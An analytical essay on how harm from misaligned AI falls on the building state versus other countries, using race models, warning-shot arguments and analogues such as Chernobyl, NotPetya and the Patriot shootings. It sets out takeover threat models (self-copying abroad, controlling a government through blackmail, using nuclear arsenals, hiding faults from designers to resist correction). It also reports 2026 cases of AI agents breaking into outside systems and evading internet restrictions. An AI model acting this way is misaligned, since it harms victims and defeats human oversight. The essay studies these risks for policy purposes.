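Several of Rendall and colleagues' arguments suggest that a takeover would spread to other countries. They report a common view that more power and resources would help an AI pursue almost any goal. If so, an AI would have no obvious reason to stop at a border, and it could copy itself abroad or offer its services to a foreign government. They also describe a danger of war between people and AI. If people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects people to try to shut it down, each may have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. An AI that ruled one country would be in this position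 with every foreign army able to destroy its data centres.

These arguments are strongest for a superintelligence. A less capable AI might control a government through blackmail and manipulation but be unable to defeat foreign armed forces. Other countries might use different models on separate networks, and they would have a chance to disconnect at the first signs of trouble. The AI might also depend on imported chips, or have goals that required nothing from abroad. Human dictators have often ruled for decades without conquering their neighbours, although they could not copy themselves and they eventually died.

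Even an AI that stayed in one country would be dangerous to the rest, because it would have that country's army, money and diplomats, and perhaps its nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If the state that built the AI had automated these decisions, the AI might not need human help to use the arsenal.

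Foreign governments might not know that a takeover had happened, since the AI could leave ministers in office and act through them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. A captured government would have good reason to look harmless. Other states' AI might not protect them either, because an aligned system may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

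Rendall and colleagues therefore think no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. They recommend that states share solutions to alignment, and point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state confident that a rival's disaster would stay within the rival's borders might be less willing to share.

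A rough calculation shows how much depends on the chance of spread. Suppose an American AI kills everyone in the United States and might then kill everyone else. At $10 million a life, the loss is about $3,400 trillion at home and, if the killing spreads, $80,000 trillion abroad. Suppose also that a takeover in a rival's country would be equally likely to spread.

| Chance that a takeover spreads worldwide | US share of the expected harm | Builder-specific cost as a share of *H_b* |
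|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 90% |
| 25% | 15% | 75% |
| 50% | 8% | 50% |
| 100% | 4% | 0% |

Even a small chance that the harm spreads abroad sharply reduces the American share of the expected harm, but it reduces the builder-specific loss only in proportion to that chance. At a 10% chance, 70% of the expected harm falls on foreigners, yet the United States still expects to lose ten times as much from a failure of its own AI as from a failure of a rival's. A small chance of spread therefore matters greatly to other countries but hardly changes the builder's own reason to be careful.

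### How a builder-specific loss affects a race

In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states lose the same amount from a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Their formula also works with two different losses, but they do not use it that way, so the results below are a new calculation. Let *C_own* be a state's loss if it wins the race and its AI fails, and *C_rival* its loss if the rival wins and the rival's AI fails. Both are multiples of the value of a safe win.

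Against a racing rival, pausing is at least as good as racing when

*P_S* − *Ps* + (*P* − *P_S*)*s*(1 − *W*) + (1 − *s*)[*P* · *C_own* − (*P* − *P_S*) · *C_rival*] ≥ 0.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both race and *P_S* its chance if it pauses alone. As before, *s* is the safety of a racing state and *W* the winner's advantage. For equal rivals with the earlier values (*s* at 0.85, *W* at 1 and the uncertainty σ at 0.1), *P* is 50% and *P_S* is 18%. The condition then reduces to

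*C_own* ≥ 3.2 + 0.64 × *C_rival*.

| What a rival's failure costs the state | Loss from its own failure at which it pauses against a racing rival |
|---|---|
| As much as its own failure | 8.9 |
| Half as much | 4.7 |
| A quarter as much | 3.8 |
| Nothing | 3.2 |
| Less than nothing: it gains as much as from a safe win | 2.6 |

Against a pausing rival, the threshold stays at 1.6 in every row, because in this model a rival that pauses never causes a catastrophe.

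Pausing against a racing rival removes a 7.5% chance that the state's own AI fails. But it also makes the rival more likely to win, so the chance that the rival's AI fails rises from 7.5% to 12.3%. If both failures would harm the state equally, pausing reduces its risk by only 2.7 percentage points. If the rival's failure wouldn't harm it, pausing reduces its risk by the full 7.5 points. A loss that comes only from the state's own AI therefore deters it from racing about 2.7 times as much as a loss of the same size that could come from either AI.

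The difference is greater if a state that pauses has no chance of winning, as seems likely under a real moratorium. It would then stop alone only if its own failure harmed it more than the rival's failure would, by at least 5.7 times the value of a safe win. Only the harm specific to the builder would restrain it.

This also holds when the race is unequal. In the earlier example, where the front runner has an 88% chance of winning, its threshold against a racing rival falls from 1.4 to just under 1 if the rival's failure does it no harm. The laggard's threshold falls from 16.4 to 4.0. Fear of a shared catastrophe restrains laggards the least, so a loss that falls only on them makes more difference.

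Limited accidents, however, are rarely costly enough to reach any of these thresholds. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, 2026) describes plausible AI accidents that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, all well short of a national catastrophe. If winning the race is worth $1 trillion, an accident that costs $10 billion gives a *C_own* of 0.01, far below the state's threshold of 3.2. A confined takeover that killed the American population would exceed that threshold a thousand times over, but it is also the case we can be least sure is possible.

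Many accidents together could justify pausing, though one alone could not. Suppose a state is racing an equally matched rival and, if it wins, is certain to have accidents but never a catastrophe. Suppose also that pausing would avoid all of these accidents, and that the rival's accidents would not harm the state. If the chances of winning are the same as before, the state should pause once its accidents would cost more than 64% of the value of winning. If winning is worth $1 trillion, that means about 64 accidents at $10 billion each. This is conceivable over many years, but a government would have to foresee the total before deciding whether to race.

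### A race in which only the careless player suffers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which failure hurts only the player that causes it, so it describes a domestic accident fairly well. Players work through a series of steps towards AI supremacy in some field. Careful players give up some of their payoff at each step to take safety precautions. Careless players skip the precautions and move faster, one and a half times as fast in the main example, but they risk a disaster that wipes out all their gains. Players tend to copy others who are doing better rather than calculate the best choice, so successful strategies spread.

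When the final prize is close and far larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on the careless player's chance of disaster:

- Below 33%, the players do best if all of them are careless, and carelessness spreads.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, care spreads.

For a speed advantage *v*, the limits are 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*), so a larger advantage raises both. "Better" means better for the players only, because the calculation leaves out losses to people outside the race. The advice to tolerate carelessness at low risk would therefore not hold for an AI whose accidents hurt bystanders.

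Even a 70% chance of a purely private disaster would not make players careful, because a disaster takes away only what a player has won, and a careful player that loses the race to a careless one has won almost nothing anyway. In the split-cost calculation, *C_own* is zero, since the disaster leaves the builder no worse off than losing the race would.

The careful player in this model also gains nothing when a careless rival has a disaster, though in a real race it might carry on and win. If the other player wins the whole prize whenever only one has a disaster, the payoffs that Han and colleagues use imply that care spreads when the chance of disaster is above 59%, rather than 78%. That is still a very high risk, but the lower threshold suggests that a state has more reason to be patient when it expects its rival to have a disaster and can survive the consequences.

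Han and colleagues find that when the prize is close, the limits stay the same even if the players share the damage from a disaster. When the prize is distant, sharing the damage leads players to take risks over a wider range. Careful players do much better in a long race because steady income counts for more than the final prize. In one example with a 60% chance of disaster, careless players win the short race, but careful strategies prevail in the long one. More competitors make the short race more dangerous, since one careless player in a large group is enough to beat all the careful ones. A government that thinks AGI is two years away may therefore accept private risks that it would refuse if it thought AGI was twenty years away.

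### What accidents take from a nation's gains

Jackson gives governments a reason to care about accidents even if no single accident would make them pause. A country that reaches advanced AI first receives the benefits over time, but it also suffers accidents, misuse and disruption, so the net benefit is what matters in the long run. Jackson expects accidents to keep happening, partly because of the work of Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that complex systems with tightly linked parts will fail in ways that no safety device can rule out. AI agents will often be used in such systems.

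A country that comes second could then overtake the winner if it manages accidents better. Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose AI costs are 5% lower than the winner's. The following figures are invented to show when such a small advantage is enough. Both countries gain 100 a year from AI, and the runner-up starts three years late.

| Winner's annual cost from AI | Winner's net gain a year | Runner-up's net gain a year | When the runner-up overtakes |
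|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 543 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 6 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | At once |

If accidents do little damage, the runner-up effectively never catches up, and a state that cares only about its position should race. A small difference in safety outweighs a lead of several years when accidents wipe out most of the gains. Jackson's argument therefore depends on accidents being far more damaging than they have been so far. He also points out that an early winner must recover large development costs, so a stream of accidents is harder for it to bear.

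According to Jackson, governments do not yet see managing AI risk as a competitive advantage. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 associates national advantage with the speed of development and deployment. China's plans include systems for monitoring risk and responding to emergencies, but do not present them as a way to get ahead. Jackson concedes that talk of competitive advantage may seem out of place if the survival of humanity is at stake, but his argument applies to the many possible futures between abundance and extinction.

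Much of what Jackson recommends is resilience, meaning the ability to withstand accidents and recover from them. Resilience reduces a country's losses from both foreign AI and its own, but it may also weaken the country's selfish reason to pay for alignment. In the earlier illustration, *H_b* was 100, *H_o* was 900, and a measure that cut the risk of failure by 2 percentage points was worth 2 to the builder. If the builder first makes its own power grid and hospitals resilient enough to halve its losses, its share of the harm falls from 10% to about 5%, and the measure is worth only 1 to it. If the measure costs 1.5, the builder no longer buys it, though foreigners are in as much danger as before.

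This effect is weaker when damage spreads back to the state that built the AI. In Jackson's worst scenarios, countries suffer repeatedly from accidents that began elsewhere, and the builder would struggle to protect itself from a failure it had helped to spread.

### Whether preventing accidents also prevents takeover

A government that dismissed AI takeover as science fiction might still reduce the risk of it if its measures against ordinary accidents also worked against takeover. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that they would, because limited and existential disasters both come from misaligned AI. A state about to deploy AI also cannot tell how likely each outcome is, so it cannot safely ignore the worst one. Under the paper's deposit scheme, a state would lose its deposit if it deployed AI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

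The superpowers could afford a full deposit, set at twice each state's loss, for limited accidents. If an accident would cost each of two states $10 billion, the deposit would be $20 billion, which both superpowers could pay. The proposal may be stronger than the paper's formula implies, because the formula subtracts the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If a state loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as described in the text, a deposit of 10 in the paper's earlier example raises the prize that triggers deployment from 1.1 to 12.2, rather than to the 2.2 given by the formula. But the United States and China would still need to agree on who held the money and who issued the certificates.

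Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that fewer accidents would mean a much lower risk of takeover. An AI with goals of its own would have an incentive to deceive its designers and resist correction, and some present systems already show deceptive behaviour. Engineers prevent accidents by finding and repairing faults, so if an AI hides its faults, they may repair every fault they find and still miss the most dangerous ones.

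A good safety record could also do harm by making people complacent. Rendall and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, which states treat as if it will work forever because it has not failed yet. After ten years without a serious accident, a government might give an AI control of weapons it would never have handed over at the start. The record would show that the AI behaved well while people could correct it, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the AI would behave once they no longer could.

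The most promising measures are probably those that do not rely on the AI's good behaviour. If a country can run its power grid by hand and keeps its data centre controls off the networks its AI can reach, it is safer both from ordinary faults and from an AI that resists shutdown. Spare transformers and disaster insurance help mainly with accidents, while tests for hidden goals help mainly with takeover. A government that cares only about accidents therefore has little reason to pay for those tests.

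Suppose that keeping manual controls would prevent $30 billion in accident losses in the United States and lower the risk that everyone in the country dies in a takeover by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million a life, the lower takeover risk is worth $34 billion, which brings the total benefit to $64 billion. A government that does not believe takeover is a risk would still keep the controls if they cost $20 billion, but not if they cost $50 billion. Concern about accidents therefore provides some protection against takeover, though less than a government that believed in the danger would pay for.

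### Whether a warning shot would slow a race

A limited disaster might frighten governments into caution before a worse one happens. Writers on AI call such an event a warning shot. *Strategic Preemption* gives the example of a trading program, told only to maximise returns, that causes a worldwide financial crash. In another example, an AI cuts off power to hospitals to balance the load on the grid.

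*Strategic Preemption* predicts that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself. It might convince both states that ruin would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of ruin cancels out of their decision about when to deploy. If each state thinks its own AI is the safer one, the warning shot makes both hurry. The paper also cites Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who find that people who see a greater risk of extinction become more impatient and invest less in preventing it. According to the paper, only a disaster severe enough to make governments introduce liability or agree to share the prize would change the incentives.

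This argument treats the warning shot as evidence of how bad a disaster would be. An accident is more naturally evidence of how likely a disaster is, and in the same model that likelihood does affect whether states deploy. With an investment of 1, if both states lower their estimate of the chance that AI is safe from 0.9 to 0.6, the prize that triggers deployment rises from 1.1 to 1.7. This is a small change, however. With a prize of 5, neither state would wait unless it thought the chance of safety was below 0.2.

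The effect is much larger if the accident changes how a state compares its own AI with its rival's. Suppose each state would lose 100 from ruin, and both rate the safety of all AI at 0.9. An accident in one country then leads both to lower their rating of that country's AI to 0.85. The country that had the accident will now deploy only for a prize of at least 7.1, because its rival's AI looks safer than its own. The rival would deploy even an AI that was worthless to it. So a domestic accident may restrain the state that suffers it while speeding up its rival.

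Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that growing evidence of danger makes a pause more likely. They point to more incidents of unpredictable AI behaviour and growing agreement among scientists that controlling AI is a problem. They also cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

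Most of their evidence concerns open letters, polls and summits. It suggests that opinion can change without a disaster, but offers little direct support for the claim that a disaster would change what governments do. Their model does suggest how it could. The worse a state thinks a catastrophe would be, the more willing it is to pause without being confident that its rival will pause too. An accident that both governments saw might make each more afraid and more confident that the other was afraid. *Strategic Preemption* excludes this possibility by assuming that the rival will deploy regardless.

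This would work only if both governments knew about the accident. A navy that loses control of its drones in an exercise can keep it secret, and has good reason to if a rival might exploit the weakness or decide to hurry. A foreign hospital whose patients have died does not have that reason for secrecy. Rivals may therefore be least likely to hear about the accidents that harm the builder most.

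## Who bore the harm in accidents so far

No misaligned AI has taken over a country, so past accidents can only show how the harm is shared when people survive and contain a failure. The closest cases date from 2026, when several American companies disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had acted on other organisations' computers without permission.

| Developer (country) | Victim (country) | Known damage | What the developer then bore |
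|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US), July | Hugging Face (US) and four accounts on other services | Exposure of some internal data and credentials; two weeks of work for the security team | Slower research, a costly review, lawsuits and a request for $100 million of computing |
| OpenAI (US), June | Services Australia, which runs the Medicare statistics portal (Australia) | Access to non-public statistics and program files, but no known access to patient records | A public apology, a parliamentary hearing and a government taskforce |
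| OpenAI (US), summer | US government websites (US) | Probing of the sites; no known damage | A pause in training, though a later incident may have prompted it |
| Anthropic (US), from April | Three organisations, not named | Break-ins; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems | A halt to outside hacking tests and a pause in some training |
| Google and Meta (US), in tests run by the security company Irregular | Outside organisations, not named | Unauthorised access in Meta's case; no known loss | An investigation at Meta |

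### What the victims lost

Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as the most serious case OpenAI has found. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* adds that some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI said the attack did not affect customer data or interrupt any service.

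The largest cost to Hugging Face was probably staff time. *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz on California's later lawsuit against OpenAI, says the victim's security team spent two weeks dealing with the aftermath. If 50 people had worked on it for ten days at $1,000 a day each, the labour would have cost $500,000. The staffing is a guess, but even $5 million would be small for an industrial accident.

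OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents also entered accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

In the Australian case, someone asked an internal OpenAI agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal on 19 June. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of program files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

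The damage to public trust may matter more to Australia than the data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Medicare is a prized institution. It also cites an August survey, taken before the breach became public, in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The agents' actions may have confirmed an already common distrust.

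Less is known about the other cases. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. Meta attributed its own case to a configuration error that had given a model internet access it was not supposed to have.

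### What the developers bore

OpenAI also suffered directly from its own agents. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI gives a milder account, but acknowledges that the agents broke through its research network before they reached Hugging Face, and that the controls it then imposed slowed its research. This fits the argument that a builder is likely to suffer first.

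At the start of October, a few days before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the clean-up, according to Information Age. It was using around 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. At that rate, a six-month review would cost at least $90 million. The company also said that the share of its computing power devoted to alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage".

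OpenAI has also given up time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts two pauses in training its most capable models between July and late September. The Associated Press linked the second pause to the US government sites, while the Press Trust of India attributed it to a later incident, in which an agent evaded internet restrictions during a training run. El Urbano de San Carlos' *OpenAI notificó a más 100 organizaciones por fallas en sus agentes* reports that OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. Nobody outside the company can say how much revenue this cost. Anthropic announced in August that it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

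Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of compute and full records of what the agents had done, but by 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The $100 million is roughly what OpenAI's review would cost over 200 days. That is far more than two weeks of a security team's time could be worth, so it looks more like a penalty or a contribution to future defences than repayment of a loss.

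The courts may make OpenAI pay more. One lawsuit over the attack was already under way in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*), and OpenAI called it meritless. California sued on 16 November. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents that California alleges counts as one violation, the penalty is $200,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack counts as one, it is $44 million. California's request that OpenAI give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices may be a more serious threat (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI replied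 that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

OpenAI's burdens were not all harm in the same sense, so it doesn't follow that it bore more of the harm than its victims did. A training pause after an accident is partly a loss from the accident and partly an alignment measure, since the company accepts the delay to make the next system safer. Counting the whole pause as both a loss and a sacrifice for prevention would overstate the developer's exposure to harm and its willingness to accept delays for safety.

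### Harm to the company and harm to its country

The damage at Hugging Face was external to OpenAI but not to the United States, because Hugging Face is an American company. If the United States is counted as the builder, the damage belongs in *H_b*, the harm to the builder itself. The same is true of the probing of US government sites. The Australian breaches were external to both OpenAI and the United States.

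If OpenAI gives Hugging Face $100 million of computing, or pays a fine to California, OpenAI is poorer but the United States as a whole is not. Such payments still give the company a reason to be careful. Only payments to other countries, such as compensation to Australia, would move part of the harm done abroad onto the United States.

American authorities had an advantage in making OpenAI answer for harm at home. Besides California's suit, a coalition of 15 states is demanding information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Australia had less power over the company. Its parliament held a hearing, but Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The government set up a taskforce, considered whether the hack had broken Australian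 law, and now has more reason to go ahead with an AI safety law planned for 2027. It also wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, which may limit how hard it presses them.

Even so, embarrassment in Australia had some effect. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August but told Services Australia only on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It sent an email to a public inbox, and staff did not notice it until the next day. By October, after the story had become public, the company was faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that it told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is a modest improvement, and faster reporting demands much less of a developer than slowing its AI would.

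### How far the 2026 record can be trusted

These cases do not support an estimate of the builder's share of the harm, *q*, because there are only a few, their damage is measured in units that are hard to add together, and the developers had considerable influence over which ones the public heard about.

Disclosed cases are probably a small part of the total. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, while California cites 80 known incidents. These figures count different things, and OpenAI's notices include cases in which an agent may have disrupted a website without reaching any restricted information.

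Victims often cannot discover a breach or identify its source on their own. Kwon agreed at the Australian hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected its attackers and reported them to law enforcement without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI identified itself five days after the attack became public. If a builder stays silent, the victim may have nobody to seek compensation from, and harm abroad will look smaller than it is.

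Companies also differ in how hard they look for accidents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a breach of an Australian government site. That is useful evidence, but it comes from the company's own search. No Chinese developers appear in the table, but this is only weak evidence that their agents behave better, because the developers may have disclosed less.

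People can also blame AI for damage it did not do. When technical failures hit Microsoft, an American bank and the US aviation authority in November, the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators found a badly installed router, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. These failures were unrelated and did not harm other countries, but a government that wrongly blamed a rival's AI for a power cut might retaliate.

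The builders in all these cases were companies, and the harm to any state was slight. An army or ministry that depended on its agents would run different risks and have more to lose by admitting a failure. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual tendency to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure how well they could hack. None of the 2026 incidents was a takeover, although Russell regards them as early losses of control. They show that misaligned agents can harm both their builder and outsiders, and that a developer may spend heavily afterwards. Larger accidents with older technologies give a better idea of how harm is divided between countries when it is serious.

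### Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. About 30 plant and emergency workers died within a few months. The authorities moved about 116,000 people out of the surrounding area that year and more than 200,000 later.

Most of the remaining harm to health is cancer, and estimates depend on models because doctors can rarely trace an individual case to the accident. *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), by a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. In *Estimates of the Cancer Burden in Europe from Radioactive Fallout from the Chernobyl Accident* (2006), Cardis and colleagues predicted about 16,000 thyroid cancers and 25,000 other cancers across Europe by 2065, though the true numbers could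 be several times lower or higher. They expected about two-thirds of the thyroid cancers and at least half of the others to occur in Belarus, Ukraine and the worst-affected parts of Russia.

Those proportions add up to roughly 23,000 of 41,000 cases, or 57%. The Soviet share would be a little larger, because this figure leaves out the rest of the country. The Soviet Union, which built the reactor, therefore suffered nearly all of the early deaths and evacuations and somewhat more than half of the predicted cancers. The remaining cancers were predicted in other countries, which had no say in how the reactor was built or run.

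The economic loss seems to have fallen even more heavily on the Soviet Union and its successors. Belarus estimated that it alone lost $235 billion over 30 years. Other European countries destroyed contaminated food and restricted farming. Britain limited the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and kept some controls until 2012. But there is no good total for these countries' losses, so the split of economic losses is much less certain than the split of medical harm.

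The Soviet Union never compensated other governments, which paid their own farmers for the losses and later helped pay for the clean-up. More than 40 countries and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development contributed to a programme costing about €2.1 billion, most of which went on a new steel shelter over the ruined reactor. Foreign states paid to contain a danger that another state had created, because a second release would have harmed them too.

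The division of harm also depends on which state counts as the builder. The Soviet government in Moscow controlled the reactor programme, but Belarus and Ukraine, which bore much of the loss, became independent in 1991. The builder's share is therefore far smaller if the builder is Russia rather than the whole Soviet Union. A large country that puts its riskiest AI projects in one region could face a milder version of the same problem, with the national government making the decisions and the region suffering most of the damage.

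The risk of heavy losses at home had not made the Soviet Union careful before the Chernobyl accident. Soviet specialists had noticed a dangerous flaw in the control rods at another plant in 1983, according to *INSAG-7*, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's 1992 report on the accident. Under some conditions, inserting the rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. The responsible organisations did not correct the flaw in time, apparently because they believed those conditions would never arise. This supports the view that builders neglect safety because they misjudge the danger, even when they would suffer most of the harm themselves.

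After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, which made them somewhat less efficient. That is encouraging for anyone who expects a warning shot to improve AI safety. But the Soviet Union didn't risk losing a decisive race by running its power stations more cautiously, so we can't infer from its response what a state would do if caution let a rival get ahead.

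Fallout also spreads differently from AI. Radioactive material decays and thins out with distance, and a reactor cannot move itself to another country. Chernobyl is therefore a reasonable guide to an AI accident that damages a region and spills over its borders, but a poor guide to one involving software that can make equally capable copies of itself.

### NotPetya

NotPetya is a closer comparison for damage that spreads through computer networks. In June 2017, attackers hid this destructive program in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It spread between computers and made their data unusable. Within hours it had reached multinational companies with offices or suppliers in Ukraine. The United States, Britain and several other governments blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

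Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage from NotPetya, which Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, the delivery company FedEx $400 million, the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain $384 million and the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. These four losses add up to nearly $2 billion, about a fifth of the total, and all four companies were based outside Ukraine and Russia.

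The program also spread to Russian companies. The state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz both reported attacks, though Rosneft said it had kept producing oil by switching to a backup system. In early figures from the security company ESET, about 80% of infections were in Ukraine. Kaspersky, a Russian security company with many Russian customers, listed Russia and Ukraine as the two worst-affected countries. Each company mostly sees its own customers' computers, so neither can establish how many Russian machines were infected. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of Russia's losses.

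NotPetya can show that a state's software may damage that state's own companies, but not that such damage is large enough to restrain the state. If Western governments are right that Russia released it, the attackers either accepted the risk to Russian firms or failed to foresee it, and Russia paid the foreign victims nothing. The United States imposed sanctions in 2018, which cost Russia something but did not undo the damage.

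The victims turned to their insurers instead. Merck claimed $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. Much of the external loss therefore moved from one group of private companies to another, rather than to the state that Western governments held responsible. Private companies might likewise bear the harm from a state's misaligned AI, especially if the state denied that the AI was its own.

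NotPetya was a weapon, so its damage counts as harm from war rather than from misalignment, even if it spread further than its makers wanted. It was also a fixed program that could not invent new methods when defenders blocked it, whereas a capable AI might be able to. According to IBTimes UK, Dario Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least 20 times the White House estimate for NotPetya. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, and the 2026 incidents caused nothing close to such losses. If he is right, though, the builder's own businesses would be very unlikely to escape the damage, because they depend on the internet as much as everyone else's.

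### The Patriot shootings

Military accidents can divide the harm differently, because the people nearest to a weapon are often the builder's own soldiers and allies. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy Hornet on 2 April, killing its pilot. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the plane, but nobody was hurt.

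Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 inquiry that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile and that the Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also blamed the crew's training, overly broad rules for classifying targets and a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment. In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, reported that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust it. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

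Two of the three people killed were British, so most of the loss of life counts as harm to others, but three deaths are too few to generalize from. The Patriot case shows that an automated weapon can endanger its owner and its owner's allies before it harms an enemy or a bystander. A state that gives AI control of air defences should expect some of the damage from errors to fall on its own forces and on allies whose help it needs.

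The United States kept the Patriot in service after the shootings. According to the board, the batteries had successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles they fired at, and commanders could reasonably think that the system had saved more lives than it had taken. An AI weapon with a similar record would probably stay in service too, with some changes to its software and training. In a war, going without an effective weapon may do much more harm than an occasional fatal error.

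The Patriot shootings illustrate how rare faults add up in a large force. The Defense Science Board pointed out that, with so many batteries and allied flights, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill. If an armed force gives AI millions of similar decisions, a fault that affects one in a million could still kill several of its own people. However, we can't infer from the shootings what a misaligned AI would do if it tried to avoid correction. They were errors of identification, the batteries did not learn or form their own goals, and human crews still had a part in the decision to fire.
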